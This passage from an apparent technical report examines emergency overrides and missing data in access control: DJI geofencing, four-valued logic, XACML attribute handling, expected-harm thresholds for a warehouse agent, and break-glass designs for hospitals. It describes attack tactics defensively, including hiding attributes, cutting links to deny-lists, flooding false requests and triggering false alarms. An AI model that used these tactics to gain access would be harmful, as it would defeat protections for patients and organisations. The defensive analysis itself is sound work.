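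The other planned fixes carry less risk. Google said it would spread data changes gradually enough to catch errors, keep new code off by default, and make its monitoring work when the main services are down.

### Flight locks on drones

DJI, the Chinese company that is the world's largest drone maker, built geofencing into its aircraft. The system compared the drone's satellite position with a map of restricted zones, such as airports and prisons. A drone could not take off inside a zone, and one that reached the edge of a zone slowed down and hovered, according to Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. In 2015 DJI added temporary restrictions, such as those above forest fires, and let users with verified accounts unlock some locations themselves (Fortune, 2015).

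Fire departments may need to fly drones in areas closed to the public. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance* is a template letter that agencies could send to DJI to have the geofencing locks lifted on all their drones. In it, the agency states that its pilots hold federal certificates and may need to fly in such areas for public safety. A crew could thus have the aviation authority's permission and still need the manufacturer's. Sending the letter in advance gave an agency a standing exception. Without one, a crew that ran into the lock at a fire had to obtain an unlock there. There seems to be no published count of emergency flights that the locks delayed or prevented.

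On January 13, 2025, DJI replaced the locks in the United States with warnings. DJI (2025) said that the pilot is ultimately responsible and that rules and awareness had developed since it introduced the system in 2013. It also cited Remote ID, which broadcasts the position of a drone and its operator so authorities can find offenders. DJI had begun making the same change in Europe a year earlier. Some observers suspected a political motive because the US government had just taken a step toward banning DJI's drones, but the company denied this, according to Jalopnik's *DJI Will No Longer Stop You From Flying Your Drone Over Airports*.

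On January 8, five days before the change took effect, a DJI drone damaged a firefighting aircraft in California, so removing the locks can't have caused that collision. AOPA, the aircraft owners' association, pointed out that the aircraft's path seems to have stayed outside the temporary restrictions then in force, so the collision isn't good evidence that the locks were useless either.

There is some evidence that the locks worked against careless pilots. DJI's former policy head, Brendan Schulman, wrote that geofencing had "contributed significantly to aviation safety", according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). A former member of a counter-drone team recalled in Commercial UAV News that dozens of times they had detected people switching a drone off and on because its motors would not start. The delay gave police time to reach the pilot before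 takeoff. Remote ID can also help police find a pilot, but by then the drone may already be in the air. DJI's change means emergency crews and everyone else have one less permission to obtain.

### Telling the causes apart

In all of these cases, someone waited for permission or a check result, but the delays had different causes. Four timestamps in a log are enough to distinguish most of these causes: when someone made the request, when it reached an approver or checker, when a decision came back, and when someone carried out the action.

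| Cause | What the log shows | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No approver | The request goes out and nobody opens it | Named deputies, or a pre-authorized action |
| Overloaded approver | Decisions come, but later and later | Fewer requests, with urgent ones first |
| Broken checker | Errors or timeouts for many requesters at once | An off switch, gradual updates, and failing open where the harm is small |
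| Approved action not carried out | A prompt decision, then a gap before the action | One person or program responsible for the action, and an alarm if it is late |

A remedy for the wrong cause can achieve very little. More remote staff would not have restarted Google's Service Control, and turning off confirmations would have left Waymo's cars to cross without help at the intersections where their confidence was lowest. In Kerr County, by the sheriff's account, abolishing the approval rule would have saved one minute. If the sergeant's approval had automatically sent the message, the alert would have gone out 17 or 38 minutes sooner, depending on which record is correct.

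## How to decide when a required fact is missing

During the Google Cloud outage of June 2025, some customers received "forbidden" messages although nobody had revoked their permissions. Such a message does not show whether a user lacks permission or the system was unable to check.

On an ordinary day, somebody can work out later whether authorization was denied or the data was missing, but in an emergency the answer determines what to try next. If the flooded warehouse's directory lists the clinic as suspended, the flood is no reason to reverse that decision. If the directory is only unreachable, a phone call might supply the missing fact. Software that records both cases as "no" cannot treat them differently.

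### Four values instead of two

Ordinary logic has two truth values, so software built on it has to treat a missing fact as either true or false. Most software treats it as false, which programmers call the closed-world assumption. This works for an airline's timetable, where an unlisted flight does not exist, but it works badly for a river gauge that has stopped transmitting, because a flood may have carried the gauge away.

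Belnap logic, named after the philosopher Nuel Belnap, has four values. They come from asking two separate questions about a statement: is there evidence for it, and is there evidence against it? For the statement "the river at the clinic is in flood", the possible answers are:

- **True:** there is only evidence for it. The gauge reads above flood level.
- **False:** there is only evidence against it. The gauge reads normal.
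- **Unknown:** there is no evidence either way. The gauge is silent and nobody has called.
- **Conflicting:** there is evidence on both sides. The gauge reads above flood level, but a road crew standing beside it reports low water.

*Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control* (Crampton and Williams, 2017) describes the last two as "lack of information" and "too much information".

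Most rules combine several facts. Suppose the warehouse may release emergency stock if the requester is a registered clinic *and* the river there is in flood. This table gives the value of the whole condition, with one fact in the rows and the other in the columns:

| and | true | false | unknown | conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | false | unknown | conflicting |
| **false** | false | false | false | false |
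| **unknown** | unknown | false | unknown | false |
| **conflicting** | conflicting | false | false | conflicting |

Every entry follows from the two questions. There is evidence for the whole condition only if there is evidence for both parts, but evidence against either part is also evidence against the whole. The one surprising result is that "unknown and conflicting" comes out as false. This is because there is no evidence for the unknown part, so there is none for the whole, while the evidence against the conflicting part counts against the whole.

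If the clinic is known to be unregistered, the condition is false whether or not there is a flood, so more evidence of the flood will not help. If the flood is certain but the clinic's identity is unknown, the condition is unknown, and the agent should look for evidence of identity. The surprising entry is also a reason to log the value of each part of the condition. A reviewer would want to know that the refusal came from a directory that returned no information and a disputed gauge reading, since both might be fixable.

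Bruns and Huth's *Access Control via Belnap Logic* presents a policy language called PBel, in which a policy returns grant, deny, conflict or gap for each request. The system must eventually either act or not act, so every conflict and gap has to be resolved into a grant or a denial. One PBel operator turns them all into denials, which amounts to failing closed, and another turns them all into grants. A third passes only the gaps to a second policy and leaves all other results unchanged. The third operator suits emergencies because an emergency policy attached with it could never overturn an explicit denial.

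A rule covers the insulin request, but a fact is missing. This differs from a gap in PBel, which arises when no rule covers a request. In Rumpole, a policy language for emergency ("break-glass") overrides, a policy can have one outcome for "no emergency" and another for "no information about an emergency". It can also react to conflicting evidence. Marinovic, Dulay and Sloman (2014) point out in *Rumpole* that other break-glass languages assume there is no emergency if the evidence for one is missing. Under such a language, the missing gauge reading would count against the clinic.

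Marinovic's doctoral thesis, also titled *Rumpole* (2011), suggests that the separate outcome might be stricter obligations or a second person who takes part in the decision. Marinovic used the model to write out the override provisions of the US health privacy rule. This shows that the language can express a real set of rules, but not that hospital staff would make better decisions with it. The policy writer also still has to make the hardest choice, which is what "unknown" should lead to.

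### How the XACML standard treats a missing attribute

XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, is the most widely used language for attribute-based rules and a standard from the industry body OASIS. An XACML decision point returns "Permit", "Deny", "NotApplicable" if no policy covers the request, or "Indeterminate" if it could not evaluate the request. These four answers resemble Belnap's values but do not match them. Crampton and Williams note that "Indeterminate" mainly reports errors, but that under one method of combining policies it also appears when two policies apply at once.

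A missing attribute is one of the errors that can produce "Indeterminate". Under the default settings, though, it usually doesn't:

1. A rule refers to an attribute, such as the requester's role, and the decision point asks for its value.
2. If there is no value, the result depends on a setting called "MustBePresent", which the rule's author can switch on for that attribute.
3. With the setting on, the result is "Indeterminate". The decision point may name the missing attribute, and the enforcement point can then obtain it and ask again.
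4. With the setting off, which is the default, the decision point gets an empty list. An empty list matches nothing, so a rule that applies only to certain roles does not apply to this request.

When a system skips a rule because a fact is missing, the effect depends on whether the rule grants or denies access. If a rule permits nurses to open a cabinet and the user's role is missing, the system skips the rule and the nurse stays locked out. If a rule denies access to suspended staff and the suspension record is missing, the system skips that rule too, and a broader rule that admits all staff may let the suspended person in. The same setting fails closed in the first case and open in the second, and nobody can tell from the final answer in either case that a fact was missing.

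Even the standard once stated incorrectly that a missing attribute always leads to "Indeterminate". OASIS's *New Issue#83*, an erratum on the committee's mailing list, corrected the passage.

The enforcement point can then erase the distinction between "Deny" and "Indeterminate", which means the decision point could not tell, again. In XACML, a deny-biased enforcement point gives access only on a "Permit", so it refuses on "Indeterminate" just as it does on "Deny". A permit-biased one refuses only on a "Deny", and the standard does not define how the basic type responds to "Indeterminate". But the standard does not prohibit consulting another decision point or resubmitting the request with more data, which could come from a call to the clinic.

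A decision point may also withhold the names of missing attributes, because an attacker could use them to learn what to forge. Honest requesters then have to guess which document would get them access.

OASIS is revising the standard. Its *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a February draft, puts the XACML model in a form that does not depend on XML and keeps the four answers. Its *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026) becomes the XML version of ACAL.

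### Gaining access by hiding a fact

If a rule stops applying when data is missing, people have a reason to withhold that data. Crampton and Morisset (2011), in *PTaCL*, named this tactic an attribute-hiding attack and believed they were the first to identify it. In their example, company A lets its employees read confidential files unless they also work for B, a direct competitor. The system refuses a request from a woman who lists both employers, but allows it when she resubmits it without mentioning B.

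Everything in the second request is true, so digital signatures would not expose her. They can prove that she works for A, but not that she has listed all her employers. Making the employer field mandatory would stop only someone who left out every employer, and she has listed one. Crampton and Morisset's language, PTaCL, handles that simpler case by giving different results when an attribute is absent and when it is present with another value. For requests that leave out only some values, they describe properties a policy needs so that withholding a fact never improves the requester's outcome.

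Software can check policies for this weakness before anyone uses them. *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (Griesmayer and Morisset, 2013) presents a tool called ATRAP. It first searches for a counterexample, which is a request that gets a more favorable decision when some of its attributes are removed. It then looks for a mathematical proof that the policy resists such attacks.

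OASIS warns about the same problem in rules that permit something *unless* a fact holds. Its example is a policy that gives access to anyone who is not a credit risk. The person may be able to suppress the credit record through privacy controls, or the server that holds it may be down, accidentally or deliberately. OASIS recommends avoiding such rules where possible.

The warehouse could have either kind of rule. Under "release unless the requester is suspended", an attacker gains by cutting the connection to the suspension list. The rule "release if the requester is on the list of registered clinics" removes that advantage, because the warehouse refuses any request it cannot check against the list. For the same reason, this rule also turns away the genuine clinic when the flood cuts the connection.

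Four-valued logic can achieve only so much in an emergency, because a policy that treats "unknown" more leniently than "false" rewards anyone who can turn a "false" into an "unknown", such as a suspended clinic that withholds its suspension record. How lenient the policy can safely be depends on how often a field is blank for innocent reasons, which is a question of probability. *On missing attributes in access control* applies this idea in computer security by treating attribute retrieval as uncertain and, in one version, assigning probabilities to it.

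Sometimes the missing fact makes no difference to the decision. A system can work out what it would decide for each value the fact might have, and if the decision is always the same, it can act on that decision. This gets slow when many facts are missing, since twenty yes-or-no facts have over a million combinations, but an emergency request usually lacks only a few. In the clinic's case, the decision depends on the missing fact, because the insulin should go to a registered clinic but not to an impostor.

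### When granting does less harm than refusing

Let *p* be the probability that a request is genuine, given everything the system knows about it, including which data is missing. Let *D* be the harm of refusing a genuine request and *W* the harm of granting a false one. For simplicity, assume correct decisions do no harm.

- Refusing does harm only if the request is genuine, so its expected harm is *p* × *D*.
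- Granting does harm only if the request is false, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *W*.

Granting is therefore better when (1 − *p*) × *W* < *p* × *D*. Adding *p* × *W* to both sides gives *W* < *p* × (*W* + *D*), and dividing by *W* + *D* gives the threshold:

*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*)

The threshold for *p* depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If they are equal, granting is better when the request is more likely genuine than not. If a wrongful override does ten times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, *p* has to exceed 0.91. For an action such as handing over a dangerous pathogen, *W* may be so large that no realistic evidence is enough, and the formula then supports always refusing.

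*Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (2026) describes several earlier ways of including risk in access decisions. In NIST's account of risk-adaptive access control, the decision depends on factors such as the strength of the requester's login, the physical location and the need of the mission. Wang and Jin quantified the risk of doctors' access to patient data, to catch doctors who look at too much while still allowing for exceptional needs. Another framework grants access when trust in the requester is at least as high as the risk. Comparing only trust and risk would leave out *D*, the harm of refusing, which in an emergency may be greater than the risk of granting access.

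### The insulin request in numbers

The flooded warehouse can serve as an example, with invented numbers that concern only the sender's identity. The missing provenance record is a separate problem, so in this example the warehouse has found another lot with complete records.

Suppose that 90% of the requests reaching the warehouse are genuine. Because of the flood, identity data is missing in 40% of the genuine requests. It is missing in 80% of the false ones, since impostors rarely have it. Out of 1,000 requests:

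- 900 are genuine, and 360 of these lack the data.
- 100 are false, and 80 of these lack the data.

That makes 440 requests without identity data, of which 360 are genuine, so *p* is 360 ÷ 440, or 0.82. If refusing a genuine clinic does 50 units of harm and supplying an impostor does 100, the threshold is 100 ÷ 150, or 0.67. Because *p* is above the threshold, granting is better than refusing.

The blank field lowered *p* from 0.90 to 0.82. If only 2% of genuine requests lack identity data in an ordinary week, the same blank field would lower *p* to 0.18 in such a week. A missing credential is much weaker evidence of fraud when half the district is offline than when the network works. A system that learned how to weigh a blank field from ordinary weeks will therefore overestimate the probability of fraud when it sees one during a flood.

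Now suppose people learn that the warehouse releases insulin without identification. More impostors request it, and the genuine share of requests falls to 60%. Out of 1,000 requests, 240 genuine and 320 false ones now lack the data, so *p* is 240 ÷ 560, or 0.43. This is below the threshold, so releasing insulin without identification, which used to be the right rule, now does more harm than refusing.

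The agent can raise *p* with a call-back, in which it calls the number that the clinic registered before the flood and asks whether the clinic sent the request. Suppose 90% of genuine requesters pass this check and only 5% of false ones do. Of the 560 requests, 216 genuine and 16 false ones pass, so *p* for a request that passes rises to 216 ÷ 232, or 0.93. The check works well because it does not rely on anything in the message, so an impostor would also have to control the clinic's phone.

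The agent should log "no answer" and "request denied" as different call-back results, for the same reason that it should separate unknown from false. If the clinic answers and denies sending the request, the agent knows that the request is false. If nobody answers, the agent learns much less, especially when phone lines are down. In this example, 10% of genuine clinics fail the check, and a request that fails has a *p* of 0.07. If only half of the genuine clinics could be reached, *p* would be 0.28.

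### A one-day supply

Suppose that, besides sending everything or nothing, the agent can send enough insulin for one day. If the clinic is genuine, this reduces the harm from 50 units to 10. If the sender is an impostor, the warehouse loses a little stock, which counts as 5 units of harm. The expected harm of sending the one-day supply is 10 × *p* + 5 × (1 − *p*).

Compared with refusing, the one-day supply prevents 40 units of harm if the request is genuine and adds 5 if it is false. It is better than refusing when 40 × *p* > 5 × (1 − *p*), so *p* must exceed 5 ÷ 45, or about 0.11. Compared with the one-day supply, a full release prevents a further 10 units if the request is genuine and risks a further 95 if it is false. It is better than the one-day supply only when *p* exceeds 95 ÷ 105, or about 0.90.

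The expected harm per request, with the lowest figure in each row in bold, is:

| Situation | *p* | Refuse | One-day supply | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of requests genuine | 0.82 | 40.9 | **9.1** | 18.2 |
| 60% genuine | 0.43 | 21.4 | **7.1** | 57.1 |
| 60% genuine, call-back passed | 0.93 | 46.6 | 9.7 | **6.9** |
| 60% genuine, call-back failed | 0.07 | **3.7** | 5.4 | 92.7 |

In the first row, a full release is better than a refusal by the simple threshold, but the one-day supply does half as much harm as the full release. In the second row, refusing is better by the threshold, but the one-day supply does a third as much harm as refusing. The threshold formula ranks the two options correctly in both rows, but it is a poor guide when a third option exists. An agent that considers only granting or refusing will therefore often choose badly, however good its estimate of *p*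 is.

When 60% of requests are genuine, sending a one-day supply also achieves most of the possible reduction in expected harm. Refusing has an expected harm of 21.4, and the one-day supply reduces it to 7.1. Calling first, then sending the full amount to those who pass and nothing to those who fail, reduces it to 5.0 if the call causes no delay. An agent that can't reach anyone can therefore still avoid most of the harm by sending a one-day supply.

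Small steps work because the first part of an aid delivery often does the most good, while the harm of a mistake grows with the amount released. Undoing a reversible step also reduces the harm of a false request. The agent could reserve the clinic's full order so that nobody else takes it, then cancel the reservation if the request is false. A one-day supply of insulin is small but not reversible, because nobody can recover insulin that a patient has injected or a thief has sold. A small step can also produce evidence, since a driver who takes the first boxes to the clinic's registered address will find out whether the clinic asked for them.

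*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes the same idea for health records. Its system judges an emergency request on verified evidence of the emergency and releases only the smallest set of records relevant to the patient's apparent condition. Disclosure can't be undone once a doctor has read a record, so keeping the release small is the main protection there.

Small steps are not always possible, because some actions, such as sounding a flood siren, cannot be divided. In other cases a small step does little good. If the road to the clinic will close tonight for a week, a one-day supply might prevent only 5 of the 50 units of harm. A full release would then be the best choice whenever *p* exceeds 0.68, as it does in the first row of the table.

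Small losses also add up. If the agent grants twenty false requests for a one-day supply, the warehouse loses 100 units, as many as if it had granted one false request for everything. The calculation for a single request leaves out this cumulative loss, so the agent also needs a limit on the total it releases without identification.

### The probabilities are guesses

Nobody in a flooded warehouse knows what share of requests are genuine. Past records are of limited help because they come mostly from ordinary weeks and often don't show whether a refused request was genuine. Giving *p* a precise value, such as 90%, could also make a guess seem more reliable than it is.

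But a rough estimate of *p* is enough if it shows which side of a threshold *p* falls on. In the insulin example, with the other numbers unchanged and no call-back, the one-day supply is the best of the three options whenever between 20% and 95% of all requests are genuine. A warehouse manager may be confident that the figure is between 60% and 90%, which is enough to choose the one-day supply. That range is too wide to choose between full release and refusal, because the better of those two options changes at 80%.

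The agent can vary each guess as far as seems plausible and see whether the best option changes. A fact that changes the best option is the one most worth a phone call to confirm, while more precision about the others won't affect the decision.

### Harms to different people

The values 50 and 100 are harder to defend than the probabilities. A wrongful refusal harms the patients of the clinic that asked, while a wrongful override harms other people, such as the patients of a clinic that asks the next day and finds the shelves empty. Putting both harms on one scale requires deciding how much one group's risk counts against another's, and that can't be determined from logs of past requests.

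The comparison is easier when the same person bears both harms. An unconscious patient whose doctor opens a sealed record loses some privacy and may gain a life-saving diagnosis, and most people can say which they would prefer for themselves. In the insulin case, the harms fall on different people, so nobody can settle the question by consulting their own preference.

An organization that doesn't choose numbers still makes the comparison implicitly. Under the formula, always refusing without identification is the right rule if *W* is enormous or *D* is close to zero, so an organization that adopts this rule acts as if one of these were true. It can make the ratio explicit by asking how many wrongful refusals it would accept to prevent one wrongful override. With *D* at 50 and *W* at 100, the answer is two. The people responsible for the warehouse should settle this before a flood, when those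 affected can object, instead of leaving it to the agent during one.

An average can also hide differences in who gets refused. Clinics with the worst connections will lack identity data most often, even when their requests are genuine. If the agent treats a blank field as equally strong evidence of fraud for everyone, it will turn these clinics away more often than well-connected ones. It could use a separate estimate for places known to be offline, but impostors would then have a reason to claim to be calling from one.

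### Attackers adapt

The most serious objection is that the formula treats *p* as independent of the rule, when the rule itself changes *p*. The share of genuine requests fell from 90% to 60% because the warehouse had adopted a generous rule. Under a full release, that fall would raise the expected harm per request from 18.2 to 57.1. Under the one-day supply, the expected harm would fall slightly, from 9.1 to 7.1, because a false request causes 5 units of harm while a genuine one still leaves 10. Total harm would still rise if the false requests were added to the same number of genuine ones. But a one-day supply is worth less to impostors, so it should attract fewer of them.

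Attackers can adapt to the call-back too. If they learn to divert the clinics' phones and 30% of false requesters pass instead of 5%, a passed call-back gives a *p* of only 0.69. That is just above the threshold for preferring full release to refusal, but far below the 0.90 at which full release does better than the one-day supply. Because the 5% estimate can become outdated, the agent's operators need to keep measuring how many false requesters pass.

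Some attackers may want the system to refuse. *Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things* (2018) describes a building that unlocks its doors in an emergency so firefighters can get in and residents can get out. An attacker who triggers the alarm without a fire can walk into restricted areas. The attacker can also trigger it repeatedly until the administrator concludes the system is faulty and switches off the emergency responses, leaving everyone unprotected in a real fire.

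The insulin rule has the same weakness. If someone sends the warehouse enough false requests to push the genuine share below 20%, the agent's best response is to refuse every request without identification, including the real clinic's. This happens because the rule estimates *p* from the share of messages that are genuine, which anyone with a computer can change. If the agent instead handles one request at a time for each registered clinic, a thousand messages in one clinic's name affect only that clinic, and one call to its registered number can settle them all.

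## How an emergency override is granted, limited and ended

The oldest kind of override works outside the ordinary access rules. An organization prepares a powerful account in advance, locks its password away, and lets staff use it when their own accounts fail. In later designs, the override is part of the access rules. This allows much narrower overrides, but they work only while the software that applies the rules is running.

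### Emergency accounts prepared in advance

*Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper by medical equipment makers' associations (the Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee), describes emergency access when normal authentication fails. Brucker and Petritsch divide the method into four steps, each of which can go wrong: creating emergency accounts, distributing them, monitoring their use and cleaning up afterwards.

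Administrators create an emergency account ahead of time, so they can decide calmly what it may do and what the system should log. The account is useless if the problem that disables the ordinary accounts also disables it. In its guidance for the login service Entra ID, Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts, with a different login method from the one administrators normally use. For example, if administrators usually confirm a login on their phones, the emergency accounts could use physical security keys. Microsoft also describes how administrators can lock themselves out when they all need approval before using their powers and nobody has named an approver. Administrators with active powers then approve requests by default, but if none has active powers, nobody can approve anyone.

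Microsoft's advice is inconsistent on whether emergency accounts should use multifactor authentication, which requires more than one proof of identity. *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends exempting at least one account, while the Entra guidance treats multifactor authentication as mandatory and recommends methods that satisfy it. An exempt account still works if the multifactor service fails, but a thief needs only its password to get in.

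Staff must be able to reach the emergency credential quickly, and nobody else should have access to it. Microsoft suggests keeping it in fireproof safes in separate places. Access can also be too narrow, as Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found during two outages in late 2025. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its security systems kept staff from the tools they needed for repairs, and some internal tools were down because they depended on the failed network. Only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, which reached few tools. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built backup authorization for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff had practiced the emergency procedures in a drill that April. Broader access should speed up repairs, but it also means more people could lose or misuse a credential.

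Microsoft recommends sending an alert for every login to an emergency account and then reviewing whether the login was a drill, a real emergency or misuse. If several people share the account, the log records the account's name but not who used it. Giving each administrator a separate emergency account solves this but creates more credentials to protect.

After an emergency, someone has to change any exposed credential and secure the account again. An emergency account can also stop working between emergencies if its credential expires or an automatic cleanup removes it for lack of use. Microsoft therefore advises testing these accounts at least every 90 days and after staff changes. It also advises changing the combination of any safe that holds the credentials when someone who knows it leaves.

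The most serious weakness is how much one account can do. Microsoft's emergency accounts have the most powerful administrator role, so a person who needs to change one setting gets control of everything.

### Emergency levels above the regular policy

Brucker and Petritsch's 2009 model replaces the powerful account with extra policies that an organization can switch on. It orders policies by strictness. A policy *p* is at least as strict as *q* if *q* allows every sequence of actions that *p* allows. The emergency levels are policies that allow everything the regular policy allows and more.

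Each level is either active or inactive, and the regular policy is always active. A separate policy names the people who may switch levels on and off. When a request arrives, the software goes through these steps:

1. It evaluates the request under the regular policy and every active level.
2. If all of them deny the request, it refuses.
3. If at least one allows it, the software uses the strictest policy that does, which is the one closest to the regular policy.
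4. It attaches that policy's obligations to the permission.

In Brucker and Petritsch's example, the regular policy lets only the patient who owns a medical record use it. A low emergency level lets every user read any record, for instance to check a patient's medication. The user must confirm the override, and the system keeps a detailed log. They also define a high level but give it no extra permission for records. Suppose a hospital lets users update records at the high level too, and adds a duty to notify the medical director. A nurse then wants to read an unconscious patient's record and correct an entry in it:

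| Active levels | Reading | Updating |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refused | Refused |
| Low | Allowed: confirm, log | Refused |
| Low and high | Allowed: confirm, log | Allowed: confirm, log, notify director |
| High only | Allowed: confirm, log, notify director | Allowed: confirm, log, notify director |

When both levels are active, the nurse can read the record without involving the director, because the low level already allows it. An emergency declared for one purpose therefore doesn't add duties to every smaller override. The confirmation screen should show her what she lacks permission to do, why, and what the risks are. During a major disaster, the hospital could drop the confirmation step for a level.

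The order of emergency levels can be ambiguous. Suppose the hospital has one level for floods and another for blackouts. Both let nurses read records, but each also allows something the other forbids, so neither is stricter. The flood level requires a call to the director, and the blackout level requires a written reason. Brucker and Petritsch admit that when both levels are active, which duty applies depends on the implementation. Two hospitals with identical policies could therefore impose different duties for the same request. A hospital can avoid this by ranking the two levels itself.

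Switching on an emergency level never takes access away, because the regular policy stays active alongside it. Some emergencies, such as a suspected break-in to the hospital's network, call for restricting access instead. For these, Brucker and Petritsch sketch a variant in which a user gets access only if the regular policy grants it and no active emergency policy denies it.

They argue that their approach makes prepared accounts unnecessary, which is true when a user can log in but lacks a permission. But the model leaves authentication to a separate service, so it can't help a nurse whose login fails, the case for which the 2004 white paper proposed emergency access.

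### A third answer besides grant and deny

In role-based access control (RBAC), permissions depend on a person's role, such as nurse or lecturer, and the system grants or denies each request. *How to securely break into RBAC* (Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues, 2009) added a third response, roughly "you may override if you accept these obligations", in a model called BTG-RBAC, after "break the glass".

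Ferreira (2010), in *Modelling Access Control for Healthcare Information Systems*, describes a prototype for confidential student records. A professor can open them and a student gets a denial. A lecturer gets the third answer, and the request continues as follows:

1. The application warns the lecturer that he lacks normal access and asks whether he wants to override. It can also ask for a reason.
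2. If he agrees, the application asks the decision engine for permission to break the glass.
3. The engine checks that his role may do so, marks the glass as broken and returns the obligations. In the prototype, the main one is an email to the person responsible.
4. The application carries out the obligations.
5. The lecturer requests the record again, and the engine grants access because the glass is broken.

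The decision engine has to record which overrides are active, and most engines at the time did not. The policy writer also chooses who gets access through an override and for how long. An override might let one role read one record for 30 minutes, or open a record for the rest of the day to every role allowed to override on it. Ferreira compares the broader kind to a hotel fire door, where one person breaks the glass and others can then use the exit.

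A shared break, where one person's override opens the record to the whole team, suits emergencies because the other members don't each have to stop and override. But only the person who broke the glass has seen the warning and accepted responsibility. The policy can require a log entry for each later reader, and probably should, because a reviewer would otherwise know only who opened the record.

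Ferreira gives three ways to end an override. The engine can close it automatically after a set time or number of accesses, a separate program can close it (for example, through an obligation to reset the glass after 30 minutes), or a person with the right role can close it by hand. Closing it by hand proved too tedious for the prototype, so the public version reset itself after a few seconds. A few seconds is enough for a demonstration but would be far too short for treating a patient.

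BTG-RBAC does not check whether there is an emergency. The person who wants access gives the reason for it, so that reason isn't evidence of an emergency, and Ferreira stresses that someone responsible must review the reasons afterwards. A Portuguese hospital tried the approach on reports containing genetic information.

### One override for one patient

A doctor in an emergency may need access to several devices and records at once. *Controlled BTG* (Tasali, Sublett and Vasserman, 2020) proposes an override session that covers all the devices connected to one patient and that patient's health records. The session starts when a clinician overrides a denial of access and lasts until a clinician declares the emergency over.

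Suppose the doctor needs to adjust a drug pump, read a monitor and open four restricted records. If each needs its own override, she gets six warnings during treatment, and a reviewer later has six overrides to assess. A session replaces these with a single override that has one beginning and one end. The reviewer still has to know what she did, but if the system has logged her actions in enough detail, software can do part of the review and return the system to its normal state. Tasali and colleagues did not build the system, so nobody has measured how much review time it saves.

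A fixed time limit on an emergency override could cut off staff in the middle of treatment if they forget about it. Without a limit, a clinician may forget to end the session, leaving the patient's devices open to misuse. Prompting staff to say whether the emergency continues, without cutting off their access, would reduce both risks.

A hospital can list resources that nobody may reach through an override, and Tasali and colleagues put the access policy itself on that list. Otherwise someone could change the policy during a short emergency to give themselves permanent access.

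The system may also be unable to meet an obligation, perhaps because the network is too slow for detailed logging. In Brucker and Petritsch's model, the system must then refuse access, although Tasali and colleagues write that earlier models leave this case open. In Tasali and colleagues' own model, the system grants access anyway and enters an "uncontrolled" state, which calls for a more thorough review, up to a full manual one.

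If an emergency prevents the system from logging an override or sending the required notification, refusing access would be dangerous. A broken mail server could stop a doctor from reading a patient's record because the notification can't be sent. But granting access anyway gives an attacker a reason to disrupt the logging first, and gaps in the log make a thorough review difficult. Requirements that the system can meet offline avoid much of this conflict. For example, it could write the log entry to a local disk and send the notification when the connection returns.

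Tasali and colleagues also found that an emergency policy can easily go wrong. They first combined their rules so that any denial took precedence, which seemed safest. A model checker, a program that searches for cases where a policy breaks a stated requirement, then found that a nurse could not change a device's flow rate during an emergency. One rule allowed the change, but a denial from an unrelated rule overrode it. The researchers fixed this by giving permissions precedence.

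The corrected example policy is very permissive. Anyone with an account can start a session, and the test requirements explicitly let a "visitor" change the flow rate during one. Tasali and colleagues have in mind a visiting doctor with temporary credentials, but the rule would also admit anyone who stole those credentials. A hospital could add a condition on the user's role, and should then rerun the checker.

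### An emergency derived from the patient's measurements

All the designs so far rely on a person to declare the emergency. In *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, software infers it from measurements of the patient:

1. A health professional logs in, identifies the patient by a biometric such as a fingerprint, and uses connected devices to measure things like heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen.
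2. The software compares the measurements with criteria for emergency states such as hypoxia (too little oxygen) and cardiac arrest. Several states can apply at once.
3. A fixed table links each state to relevant categories of past care. These categories set the limit on disclosure.
4. An outside authority checks the identities and a digital fingerprint of the measurements. It then issues a signed token that names the professional, the patient, the permitted categories and an expiry time.
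5. The record system releases only the episodes of care that match those categories, and logs the use of the token.

In simulations with 500 artificial record items, the system released 22% of them for trauma and 7% for hypoglycemia (low blood sugar). With 1,000 items, the shares fell to 14.5% and 4.5%. The simulations measured how much the system withheld, but not whether a doctor would have had the information she needed. If an old dental visit mentions a drug allergy and the table doesn't link dental care to trauma, the trauma team won't see the allergy.

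The patient's consent settings have no effect on what the system releases in an emergency. This is sensible for an unconscious patient who never filled in a consent form, but harder to justify for a patient who had deliberately refused consent.

### When measurements are missing or forged

Suppose the oxygen sensor is broken. Each emergency state has a criterion that is either met or not met, with no value for "unknown". If the software treats a missing reading as "not met", as it would a healthy reading, and no other criterion is met, it finds no emergency. There are then no permitted categories, and the doctor gets no records.

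Partial data can cause a subtler error. If an injured patient also has low blood sugar that nobody has measured, the doctor may get the records for trauma but not those for hypoglycemia. The framework's evaluation did not cover missing measurements. One remedy would be to treat missing data as a separate case, as the policy language Rumpole does with its "no information" outcome. The system could then release a small basic set of records, such as allergies and current medicines, once a second professional confirms the emergency.

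The design also hasn't been tested against forgery, because it assumes that the measurements are authentic and the record system is trustworthy. The digital fingerprint can reveal whether someone changed the measurements after the system computed it, but not whether they came from this patient. The professional who wants the records also operates the devices, so she could attach the sensor to someone else or feed in invented values.

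The biometric check limits this kind of fraud. A curious employee couldn't open a celebrity's file from her desk without the celebrity there or a copy of the celebrity's biometric. Hospitals could also have registered devices sign their readings, although a signature would show which device took the reading but not whose finger was in it. Reviewers can later check the notes for treatment, which should be recorded there if the patient had a real oxygen emergency.

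### The designs side by side

| Design | Who starts it | Evidence needed | What it covers | When it ends | Open to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared account | Anyone holding the credential | None | Everything the account can do | When staff secure the account again | Theft, and shared use that hides the user |
| Emergency levels | A person authorized to activate a level | Left to the organization | Whatever the active levels add | When someone deactivates the level | A false alarm, or a level left on |
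| BTG-RBAC | A user whose role may override | The user's own reason, if required | From one role and record to many roles | After a time or number of uses, or by hand | False reasons, and others using the same break |
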